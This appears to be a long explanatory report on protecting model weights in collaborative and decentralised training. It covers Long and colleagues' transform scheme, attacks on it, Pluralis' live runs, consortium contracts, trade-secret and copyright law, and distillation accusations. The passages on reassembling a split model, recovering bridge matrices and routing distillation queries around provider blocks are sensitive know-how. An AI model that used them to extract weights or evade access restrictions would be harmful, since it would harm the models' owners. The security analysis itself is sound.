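Long and colleagues assume that far more machines are available than the network can use. Ten stages with ten copies each provide only 100 places. If 10,000 machines are available to fill them, an attacker who owns 0.1% of the machines has ten, nearly all of which are waiting at any time. Long and colleagues expect valuable models to attract such a surplus of machines, as cryptocurrencies have.

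A smaller network is much easier to attack. If someone placed 20 machines at random in a seven-stage network, they would have about a 70% chance of covering all seven stages at the same moment. Pieces from the same moment fit together, so the transforms would not stop the attacker from assembling the model. Twenty consumer graphics cards are cheap to rent, so the method works only if honest participants greatly outnumber any attacker.

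The formula also omits an attacker that stays in one stage. Long and colleagues assume that participants know the bridge matrix only between neighbouring time steps, but a machine that remains in stage 2 receives every transform on both sides of that stage and can save them all. In a seven-stage model, machines in stages 2, 4 and 6 would together receive every transform at every boundary between stages. A fourth machine could collect the remaining stages one by one, and the attacker could use the saved transforms to fit them together. This would work best after training, when the underlying weights no longer change. Long and colleagues recommend letting machines keep their stage, which hinders an attacker that moves between stages but helps one that stays put. Moving machines around would interrupt the attacker's record of transforms, but it would also show the attacker more of the model.

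### What the tests measured

In exact arithmetic, the transforms do not change a model's answers, but computers round numbers. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to two public language models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with one billion. At 32-bit precision, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, changed by less than 0.01.

At the 16-bit precision common for running language models, rounding errors from repeated transforms built up until the models were unusable. Long and colleagues solved this by keeping a more precise copy on disk, applying each transform to that copy, and then reloading a 16-bit version. At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days. A model in service for a year would need about 100 times as many, though rounding errors from orthogonal matrices should grow only in proportion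 to the number of transforms.

Answering queries took about 3% longer with the transforms and needed 10% more graphics memory and 0.1% more bandwidth. One transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to training time. Three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, ended within 0.01 of the loss they reached without transforms. Training went much worse with matrices that also stretched the results noticeably. In the largest model, a moderate amount of stretching raised the final loss from 3.16 to 4.48.

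These training results depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns calculated corrections into changes to the weights. Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual choices for language models, keep a running average of each correction's square. Squaring removes the sign, and without it nobody can work out what the average should be after a transform. Corrections of (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have squares of (9, 16), but after a 45-degree rotation the squares are (0.5, 24.5) for the first and (24.5, 0.5) for the second. Long and colleagues therefore used Muon, a newer optimiser that does not store squares.

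Long and colleagues simulated all of this on single machines, with models of roughly a billion parameters. They did not test the method over a real network or against side-channel attacks.

### The cost of repairing mismatched pieces

An attacker who has every stage from different times could try to repair the model by training it further. Long and colleagues use this attack to estimate the excludability ratio,

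$$E = \frac{C(M')}{C(\hat{M})},$$

where $\hat{M}$ is the network's model, $M'$ is the attacker's equally good copy, and $C$ is the computing that each takes. The attacker's cost includes its work for the network. Long and colleagues count two models as equally good if their performance differs by no more than a chosen tolerance, such as 0.5 points of perplexity. A ratio of 1 means that the attacker gains nothing by joining. If an attacker can simply collect matching pieces, the ratio is close to zero.

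When Llama 3.2 was scrambled so that no two neighbouring layers matched, its perplexity rose above 60,000, similar to that of an untrained model. Bringing it back down to 20 took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to the same level. With orthogonal transforms, reaching a perplexity of 17 took about 80%.

This falls short of Long's original condition that extraction should cost more than training. Long and colleagues now argue that a large model would be out of an attacker's reach even if extraction cost only a tenth as much as training. For a model that costs $100 million to train, that would be $10 million, which would deter an individual but perhaps not a large company. At a ratio of 0.6, extraction would cost $60 million, which few attackers would be willing to spend.

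However, the ratio depends on the best possible attack, and Long and colleagues tested only one kind. A better attack could lower it, so the measured 60% is an upper limit on the protection rather than the guaranteed minimum they present it as. They also treated every layer as its own stage, but a real stage contains several layers that still fit together, which leaves an attacker fewer boundaries between stages to repair.

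An attacker could also leave the stolen weights unchanged and search only for the missing bridge matrices. A ten-stage model of this size has nine joints, and their bridge matrices contain about 38 million unknown numbers in total, roughly 3% of the model's parameters. This narrower attack might need far less computing, but Long and colleagues report no test of it.

### Working out the missing matrix from matching results

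Long and colleagues do discuss a way to calculate the bridge matrix directly. If the same input passes through a joint at two different times, the results $X$ differ only by the transforms applied in between:

$$X(t') = X(t)\,\hat{T},$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the bridge matrix. In the two-by-two example, suppose the attacker records the first stage's results for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the start they are (1, 2) and (0, 1), and after both transforms they are (1, −2) and (0, −1). The second number has changed sign each time, which reveals the bridge matrix. For a model that passes on 2,048 numbers per word, the attacker would need results for at least 2,048 words or pieces of words, a few pages of text. The excludability ratio would then fall almost to zero.

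Long and colleagues reply that the same input is very unlikely to appear twice, because the network draws its training text at random from an enormous collection. An attacker who also held an earlier stage both times could repeat the input by sending the same false results forward. But the network could compare those results with the output of other machines in that earlier stage, and would probably expel the attacker before the second attempt.

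This defence is reasonable during training but weaker once the network sells answers, because a participant can also be a customer and submit the same text twice. The participant would have to repeat each query until the network routed it through the participant's own machines. Orthogonal transforms preserve the lengths of the results, which would help the participant recognise its own text. Long and colleagues do not discuss this case. The network could refuse repeated queries or add random words to each, though either would make the service somewhat worse for honest customers.

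### What live training has shown

Pluralis has shown that strangers can train a divided model over home internet connections. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, it used its Agora system to train Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion words and word pieces. In total, 330 outside machines took part, up to about 60 at a time. Avraham and colleagues report that the network produced 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster. Its combined rated speed equalled that of only about 40 H100 chips, half as many as the OpenFold3 companies used.

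In this run Pluralis had the full weights, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever does. Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, placed four more machines in each middle stage, and saved copies of the weights in cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that "this run was not decentralized". Keeping both ends of the model stopped outsiders from collecting all of it, but only because everyone relied on Pluralis.

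Outsiders could still try to collect the five middle stages, which contained 20 of the 32 layers. Pluralis admitted 208 clients, counted by internet address, and later readmitted 106 of them. It assigned newcomers to whichever stage needed machines. If that was effectively random, a contributor with one machine would have needed about 11 admissions to see all five stages. Avraham and colleagues don't say whether anyone tried. They also don't estimate what it would cost to train replacements for the missing ends, so the excludability ratio of Pluralis-8B is unknown.

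The paper cites the transforms as a way to protect the weights but does not describe using them in the run. Pluralis-8B was trained with AdamW, which the transforms do not support. On its website, Pluralis presents later research on a version of Muon that works better with the compression Agora needs for slow connections, which may remove one obstacle to using the transforms.

Other parts of Agora would need changes too. Machines in the same stage regularly average some of their weights while training continues. If one machine had applied a transform and another had not, the average would be useless. Newcomers download their stage's weights while still waiting for a place, so for the two-step delay to work, the network would have to withhold the weights until the wait was over.

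Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists one more recent run, a 13-billion-parameter model that the company trained briefly in September 2026 to test new ways of coordinating machines and routing results. The page does not list the transforms among the research behind Agora. The live runs are therefore good evidence that a large model can be trained in pieces, but they have not tested whether a participant could reassemble it. Even without this protection, 612 clients applied for the run's 60 or so places, so people will contribute, at least at this scale, before anyone has shown that the model cannot be taken.

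## The case for contracts and courts

Hospitals and drug companies in a consortium can sue one another because they have known addresses and assets, whereas a stranger who joins an open training network under a false name risks little more than expulsion. A written agreement also costs far less than encrypted training, works with any kind of model and doesn't reduce accuracy. It can forbid things that no enclave prevents, such as training an imitation on the finished model's answers.

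To make a leaker pay, the group has to trace the leak and then win in court. If it has a 50% chance of tracing the leak and then a 40% chance of winning, the payment would have to exceed $5 million to deter a member that could sell the model for $1 million. Whether the group could collect that much depends on what its members agreed beforehand and on the law that applies to whoever bought the model.

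### What the members need to agree on

Most consortia start from a template. One example is the *Model Consortium Agreement for IHI actions* (2025) from EFPIA, the European drug industry's association. It is for projects of the Innovative Health Initiative, a partnership between the EU and health companies. It has separate provisions on what each party brings to the project, who owns the results, how the parties may transfer or license the results, and how they protect and publish them. A group that trains a model together needs to write these provisions carefully.

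Ownership is the most important issue. VInnovate's *Consortium Agreement* builds on DESCA, a template agreement that many EU research projects use. By default, each party owns the results it generates, and parties that generate a result together may own it jointly. Federated averaging mixes every member's contribution into every parameter, so joint ownership is the natural outcome.

Joint ownership can undermine secrecy. Under the standard terms of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, each joint owner may grant non-exclusive licences to outsiders if it gives the other owners 45 days' notice and fair compensation. A member that sold the model could argue that it had only forgotten to give notice. The parties may agree on different terms, and a group that wants secrecy should do so or have a single company own the model and license it to the members.

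The agreement also has to define the model. Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development* defines "AI Model" to include the associated parameters and weights. The model contract of FFG, Austria's research funding agency, includes know-how and trade secrets in a project's results. A federated group would also want to list the versions from every round, add-on modules, and anything a member derives from them by further training or distillation. Otherwise a member could sell the version from round 85 and argue that the agreement covers only the finished model.

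Rules on permitted use should specify the purposes for which a member may run the model, the machines it may use and the people who may run it. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked its model, so each member should be liable for everyone it gives access to. The server's operator needs to sign too. Barbereau (2025) observes that whoever controls the server has considerable power over the training and may also have a say in commercialisation and ownership. Duan (2023), in *Towards Open Federated Learning Platforms*, argues that the server's dominance makes data holders less willing to take part, and proposes a form of federated learning in which they cooperate by contract.

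An audit clause might require members to log who opens the model files and to admit an inspector after a suspected leak. Members that compete with each other will probably insist that the inspector be independent. The members can also agree in advance on a tracing test and on what happens if it points to one of them, such as requiring that member to produce its logs.

Damages for a model that nobody sells are hard to calculate, so it is useful for the contract to fix a sum in advance. English courts enforce such sums unless they are out of all proportion to the legitimate interest they protect, and US courts generally require the sum to be a reasonable estimate of the loss. Research templates tend instead to cap liability, often at a party's share of the project's costs, with exceptions for deliberate acts. A hospital with a €300,000 share that carelessly let the model leak might then owe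 no more than €300,000.

A member that leaves should delete its copies and confirm this in writing, although nobody can check that it has deleted them all. Its duty of confidentiality has to last as long as the model is valuable. DESCA's default is five years after the project ends, which may be too short for a model trained on decades of laboratory data.

When members come from several countries, they often choose arbitration. More than 170 countries have agreed to enforce arbitrators' awards under the New York Convention. The hearings are also private, so the group can present its model without publishing it. But arbitrators generally have no power over anyone who didn't sign the agreement.

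### Trade secrets

The group's best claim against such an outsider is usually under trade-secret law. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* explains that the US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information if it has independent economic value because others don't generally know it and can't readily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. EU Directive 2016/943 has nearly the same test, and private weights fit both well. If the group started from a public model, only what the group added can be secret.

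Ten hospitals that share a model under a duty of confidentiality can still keep it secret, but an operator that sends it to millions of phones without restrictions probably can't. The owner also has to tell the court how it protected the secret. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* reports that a district court in North Carolina dismissed a claim over insurance software because the owner had not described its measures adequately, though the appeal court was more lenient. An enclave may help a group's case even if a determined thief could defeat it, because the law requires only reasonable measures.

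Owners also lose cases when they describe their secrets too vaguely. In January 2026 a US appeal court ruled against Applied Predictive Technologies, a software company that had accused a competitor of taking 14 trade secrets. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) reports that the company had failed to define them clearly. The developer xAI had a similar problem when it challenged a California law on disclosing training data. EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reports that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle but found that xAI's arguments only generalised about the industry. Thompson Hine's *Trade Secret Quarterly* (2026) explains that US appeal courts disagree about how precise an owner must be when it first sues. A consortium should find it easier than most owners to define its secret, because it can point to a specific file.

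A buyer is liable under the US Act if it knew, or had reason to know, that the model came from someone with a duty to keep it secret. In the EU, it is liable if it knew or ought to have known. A company that bought the model innocently can therefore become liable if it keeps using the model after the group writes to explain where it came from. An EU court may let such a company pay compensation and continue using the model if stopping would harm it disproportionately. The compensation can't exceed what a licence would have cost.

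Both laws allow independent development, so the group has to show that the seller's model derives from its own. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses xAI's allegation that engineers took its source code before one of them joined OpenAI. Without deep access to the defendant's systems, training data and weights, it may be impossible to show that stolen code contributed to a particular model. A consortium is in a better position if someone has copied its whole model, because it can compare the two files once a court orders the defendant to hand over the suspected copy.

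The burden of proof can decide such a case. In July 2026 another US appeal court overturned a $40 million verdict Comet Technologies had won against XP Power. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP Power had to prove it could have discovered the secrets lawfully.

Trade-secret law's biggest weakness is that publication can end the protection. In 1999 a program for unlocking DVDs spread across the internet, and the film industry's licensing body sued people who had posted it, including Andrew Bunner. A California appeal court ruled in 2004 that the licensing body was not entitled to an injunction against Bunner, because the information was probably no longer secret by the time he posted it. The leaker remains liable after a public release, but people who later download the file may not be. A group that finds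 its model on an obscure forum therefore has a strong reason to act within hours.

### Copyright

Copyright would solve this problem if it covered a model's parameters, because it survives publication and doesn't depend on what a copier knew. It protects the code that trains and runs a model, but it is doubtful that it also protects the parameters.

In the US, copyright requires a human author and at least a little creativity. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone is not enough, so the cost of training a model doesn't help. The best argument for protecting the weights is that people choose the architecture, data and settings, much as a photographer chooses the subject, lighting and angle before the camera mechanically records the picture. But a photographer's choices are visible in the picture, while nobody chose or could have predicted that a particular parameter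 would be 0.29, and that value is purely functional.

EU copyright law raises much the same difficulty because it requires the author's own intellectual creation. The EU has a separate database right that takes investment into account, but the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures that only investment in collecting existing data counts, not investment in creating new data. Training creates the parameters, so this right probably doesn't cover them either.

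Meta relied on copyright when it tried to contain the LLaMA leak. On 20 March 2023, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice through a contractor, OpSec Online. The notice named one repository, llama-dl, and described Meta as the owner of copyright or other exclusive rights in LLaMA. It didn't mention the weights or explain which part of the model was an original work. Because Meta had said that most copies of the repository infringed in the same way, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

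Meta also approached other sites. At Hugging Face, osanseviero wrote in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had requested a page's removal as an unauthorised distribution, and asked both sides to comment publicly.

The notices showed that a copyright claim can get links removed quickly and without a judge, but they did not establish that Meta owned a copyright in the weights. GitHub publishes the notices it receives without judging their merit. Its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns that facts, including data, are generally not eligible for copyright. It also explains that if a user objects, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the claimant goes to court. No court appears to have ruled on Meta's claim. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* cites a Business Insider report that Meta had used copyright to protect its own model while arguing against copyright claims by others.

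### Unfair competition and the Douyin ruling

A Chinese court has protected a model's parameters without deciding that they were a trade secret or a copyright work. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, against Yiruike, the operator of the camera app B612.

Douyin launched a feature on 15 June 2020 that turned users' faces into comic characters in real time. Artists had drawn characters by hand to match photographs of real people, and Douyin had trained a model on the pairs. Seven weeks later, B612 launched a similar feature. Douyin sued for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and asked for more than five million yuan (about $700,000).

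中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, an official Beijing casebook on technology and law, gives the most detailed public account of the evidence. The trial court first asked whether Douyin had an interest worth protecting. It found that Douyin had spent heavily on designing, training and adjusting the model, and had gained users, income and a competitive advantage from it.

The court then had to decide whether Yiruike had used that model. Technical experts found that the two features produced pictures with the same style, similar details and similar flaws. The models also closely matched in structure, resolution, activation functions and the data in their convolutional layers (which detect patterns in an image). Yiruike replied that an outside company had developed its model independently, but could not produce adequate records of the development or training. Because Yiruike could also have had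 access to Douyin's model, the court concluded that Yiruike had copied it.

The appeal court agreed. It considered direct copying highly probable and held that Yiruike had to bear the consequences of its missing evidence, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*. Yiruike had saved the time and money needed to draw the training pictures and train a model, and then competed for the same users. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) notes that the court relied on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on honest business conduct, not on copyright.

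The court awarded Douyin 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, about $220,000 in total, and rejected its other claims. An award of that size wouldn't deter someone who could sell a model for $1 million, even if they were certain to lose in court.

The ruling is still encouraging for consortia. The general clause doesn't require the model to be secret, and a defendant with a nearly identical model may have to show how it was developed. China's Supreme People's Court has since included the case in a list meant to guide other courts. However, the casebook warns against applying the clause too broadly, and says that similarities resulting from public technology or lawful improvement should remain legal.

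Another case in the casebook suggests that the clause can help even after publication. A company had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech and published 200 hours of it under an open licence. Another company then offered those 200 hours on its own website. The court held that they were neither a trade secret nor a copyright work, but still awarded 102,300 yuan because ignoring the licence was dishonest business conduct. A company that sells a leaked model in China might face the same argument, although the owner of the speech data had published it itself.

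Such a claim is harder to bring in the United States. Most states have adopted a uniform trade-secrets act that displaces many other civil claims over the same taking of a secret, though not claims for breach of contract.

### Prosecution and sanctions

Prosecutors can search offices and seize computers, which helps a group that can't get hold of the suspect model. Under US law, an individual who steals a trade secret faces up to 10 years in prison. If the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, the charge becomes economic espionage and the maximum rises to 15 years.

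The best-known recent case is that of Linwei Ding, who copied thousands of pages of confidential information while working as an engineer at Google. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge saw no evidence that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government.

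Ding received a light sentence for the remaining counts. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports one year minus a day in prison, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Ding is appealing. Other insiders have received longer sentences. For example, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who copied more than 3,600 files on missile-detection technology, got 46 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

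In October 2026 prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. None of these cases was about a trained model's weights. Ding's files described the hardware and software of Google's data centres. The same statute would cover weights that qualify as a trade secret, but prosecutors must prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, and they decide whether a case is worth pursuing.

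Foreign buyers may be beyond the reach of both prosecutors and civil courts. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* describes a newer American response, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which the government first used in February 2026. In October the government applied the Act to Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and to four entities connected with the investor MiraclePlus. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in or buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. This could hurt a start-up that needs American investors. But the sanctions don't compensate the victim, and a small consortium can't count on a government to take up its case.

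### Export controls

Export controls apply when a technology crosses a border, whether or not its owner consents. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send most countries the weights of unpublished models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

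The rule wouldn't have affected most consortia anyway. The OpenFold3 companies used about 58,000 chip-hours, or $2.1 \times 10^{8}$ chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, that is about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, one five-hundredth of the threshold.

China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

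Such controls could give a government a reason to punish a leak abroad. They could also hinder honest training, because sending a restricted model to a foreign member every round means exporting it each time.

### Watermarks as evidence

As of December 2026, no published judgment appears to have relied on a watermark in a model to prove that someone copied or leaked the model. The Beijing court compared the two models directly, and the casebook does not mention a watermark. A court could in principle accept one as evidence. US judges admit expert evidence if the method is reliable, and they consider whether others have tested it, how often it errs and whether specialists accept it. The error rate is likely to be the most contested point.

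The Beijing approach would often be enough to show that a model came from a consortium, because the group can compare the suspect file with its saved versions. To identify the leaker as well, the group needs a traceable watermark or other evidence, such as access logs, payments or a witness.

A plaintiff who proves copying must also show that it violated a legal right. In *Feist*, the telephone company Rural had put a few invented entries in its directory to catch copiers, and four of them turned up in Feist's directory. Rural could clearly prove the copying, but it still lost because its alphabetical list of names and numbers had no copyright. A consortium with a perfect watermark would be in the same position if it had no contract and had failed to keep its model secret.

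### A leak across a border

Suppose five hospitals in Germany, France and the Netherlands train a model that finds tumours in scans. They own it jointly, and their agreement forbids transfers to outsiders and sets a payment of €3 million for a deliberate leak. A manager at the German hospital sells a copy to a company in Ohio, which offers it to American clinics. Another member tries the product and finds that it gives the group's secret answers to the trigger images.

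| Who sues | Whom | For what | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other four hospitals | The German hospital | Breach of contract; breach of Germany's trade-secrets act | That the copy came from this hospital |
| The hospitals as joint owners | The Ohio company | Misappropriation under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act | That the product derives from their secret model, and that the company knew or had reason to know someone had broken a duty of secrecy |
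| The Ohio company | The German hospital | Breach of any promise that it had the right to sell | The promise and the company's own losses |
| Patients | The hospitals or the company | Compensation under data-protection law | A breach of the law and harm resulting from it |

The claim against the German hospital depends on tracing. The claimant has to convince a German judge that the hospital was the source, a stricter standard than the "more likely than not" of American civil courts. The hospital may reply that the mark is unreliable, or that the server's operator leaked the copy. If the manager acted alone, the hospital is still liable under an agreement that makes members responsible for their staff, and it can try to recover the money from the manager.

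The group can bring a claim against the company without naming the leaker. All five hospitals had promised secrecy and none had permission to sell, so the company's copy must have come from a breach, unless the server's operator released it lawfully or the company can point to another honest source. An ownership watermark is therefore enough to start the claim. The group can then ask the court to order the company to produce its weights, emails and purchase records. A company that bought a hospital model cheaply and never asked who else owned it will find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the breach.

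If the company earned $2.4 million from the model, the court can award that sum. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, the court can add as much as twice that sum, for a maximum total of $7.2 million. It can also order the company to stop. The group must sue within three years of when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it.

The German manager could face prosecution at home. Germany's trade-secrets act allows up to three years in prison for disclosing a secret for gain, and up to five if the offender knows someone will use it abroad.

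If the buyer were in China, the group would probably have to sue there, where the company and its assets are. China IP Law Update describes two rulings that suggest this can work, in which the courts held both the leakers and the receiving companies liable. A New Zealand diagnostics company won 1.8 million yuan from a former employee and the Wuhan company to which the employee had passed a secret production process. A compressor manufacturer won 166 million yuan (about $23 million) from two companies and two of their founders, who had set up the business while still working for the manufacturer.

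The group's position would be much worse if the manager had posted the model on the internet and the Ohio company had downloaded it months later. The model might no longer be secret, copyright probably wouldn't cover it, and the company has no contract with the hospitals. The group could still collect €3 million from the German hospital, provided it could trace the leak and the hospital could pay.

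### If the model reveals patients' data

A leak may also create duties towards the patients whose scans the hospitals used. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies to a model that contains personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract the data from it or obtain them through queries is insignificant, given all the means that person is reasonably likely to use.

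A leak makes this harder to satisfy because the group no longer controls who can attack the model. Even a membership inference attack could matter, since learning that someone was in a cancer model's training data may reveal a diagnosis.

If the model does contain personal data, its unauthorised disclosure is normally a personal data breach. Each hospital responsible for the data must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put patients at risk. If the risk is high, the hospital must also tell the patients. American hospitals have similar duties under the health-privacy law HIPAA and have up to 60 days to inform patients. A group that hoped to settle quietly with the leaker may therefore have to disclose the leak.

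Patients can claim compensation for the harm they suffer. If several hospitals are jointly responsible for the same unlawful processing, a patient can recover the full amount from any of them, and that hospital must then seek contributions from the others. A hospital can escape liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the leak. The agreement should therefore specify who tests the model for memorised data, who reports a breach and who pays.

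Data-protection law also gives the group a way to act against a buyer whom copyright and trade-secret law can't reach. A company needs a legal basis to use a model containing European patients' data, and a buyer of stolen weights would struggle to find one. The European board says that authorities can order the erasure of a model developed unlawfully, so they might order a company in Europe to delete its copy even after the weights have become public. But to request this, the hospitals would have to argue that their own model exposes their patients' data, which could lead the authority to examine whether they should have trained it at all.

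## The case for letting the parameters circulate

Marks, encryption, transforms and lawsuits are worthwhile only if exclusive possession of the model is worth more than they cost. Critics of secrecy doubt that it is, because free models are now nearly as good as closed ones and a competitor can copy much of a hidden model from its answers. They also object on safety grounds, because if nobody can take a model out of a network, there may be nobody who can examine it or switch it off.

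### Networks that give the model away

Several projects train models over the internet and publish the weights. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters trained on machines from about 30 contributors. INTELLECT-2 followed in May 2025, with 32 billion parameters. Volunteers' computers generated practice answers to mathematics and programming problems, and a smaller group of trusted machines used those answers to improve an existing open model from Alibaba. Every volunteer needed the current weights, but nobody had a reason to leak a model that would soon be public. For INTELLECT-3, in November 2025, Prime Intellect went back to a conventional cluster of 512 chips.

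Nous Research, another American company, opened its Psyche network in May 2025 and began training a 40-billion-parameter model from scratch. In December it published Hermes 4.3, which it had adapted on Psyche from a 36-billion-parameter model by ByteDance.

The largest of these models came from Templar, a project on the Bittensor blockchain. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that anyone with suitable hardware could help train without asking permission. Participants trained their own copies for a while, then exchanged heavily compressed summaries of how the parameters had changed. This method is close to federated averaging, and here too each participant held the whole model.

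*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that the 72-billion-parameter model scored between 56% and 82% on four standard tests, compared with 33% to 72% for INTELLECT-1. It was also competitive with conventionally trained models of similar size. But one of those was Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so the comparison is of little use in judging whether open networks can match today's best models.

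None of these projects has had to fund itself by selling a secret model. Prime Intellect raised $15 million from investors in early 2025, and Nous Research raised $50 million. Templar paid participants in cryptocurrency according to how useful their updates were. Bittensor creates new coins for such payments, which slightly lowers the value of existing coins, so the people who hold those coins bear the cost. Governments can also pay for training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

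This weakens but doesn't refute Long's argument that people will contribute only if they can own shares in a model nobody can extract. Investors and coin buyers expect a return eventually, and Long was writing about models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. His prediction that companies would stop publishing such models has come true only in part. Meta and Alibaba built their reputations on open weights, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an interface, while other large companies still publish theirs.

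### How far free models trail the best closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones, counting from when a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

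Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Both measures depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers of open models may tune them to the public tests, either deliberately or because the questions ended up in the training data. The true lag may therefore be longer than the headline figures, and longer still if closed developers have better models that they haven't released.

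Even a lag of ten months leaves little time to recover the cost of a general language model by keeping it secret. If a group built a frontier model, its customers could download an equivalent within a year. The networks that train over the internet are far from building one. In 2024 Meta gave away a version of Llama 3.1 that is about the size of Pluralis-8B and was trained on roughly 30 times as much text, so a thief would have no reason to spend weeks collecting the pieces of the Pluralis model.

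### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its original form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives possible next word $v$ the probability $q(v)$ and the student gives it $p(v)$, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_v q(v)\,\log p(v).$$

Suppose the teacher continues a sentence with "ship" with probability 0.7, "ferry" with 0.2 and "bus" with 0.1. A student trained on these probabilities learns that "ferry" is a reasonable alternative and "bus" a poorer one. An online service usually returns only the chosen word, so the student learns "ship" and needs more examples to learn the rest. Anyone who holds the weights, including a participant in ordinary federated learning, can obtain all the probabilities.

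Text alone is often enough to transfer a particular skill. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach appeals to companies that are short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

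Distillation doesn't reproduce everything the teacher can do, and the student's developer still needs a capable model to start from and computers to train it. But distillation makes hiding the parameters less useful, because when a network sells answers from an unextractable model, buyers can use those answers to train imitations of it.

### The American accusations and the replies

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly shared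 premium subscriptions among teams of developers, sent requests through resellers called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and used software that switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object to the six companies' breaches of the providers' terms of use and claim that distillation is the core of the companies' development work. They say, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

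The advisory describes models and methods in detail but publishes little of the underlying evidence, and some of its details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025 according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek released later versions of its models, so the agencies may simply have the period wrong.

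Separate evidence of large-scale distillation comes from Anthropic, which alleges, according to Fox News, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, but it is also the party that can see the accounts.

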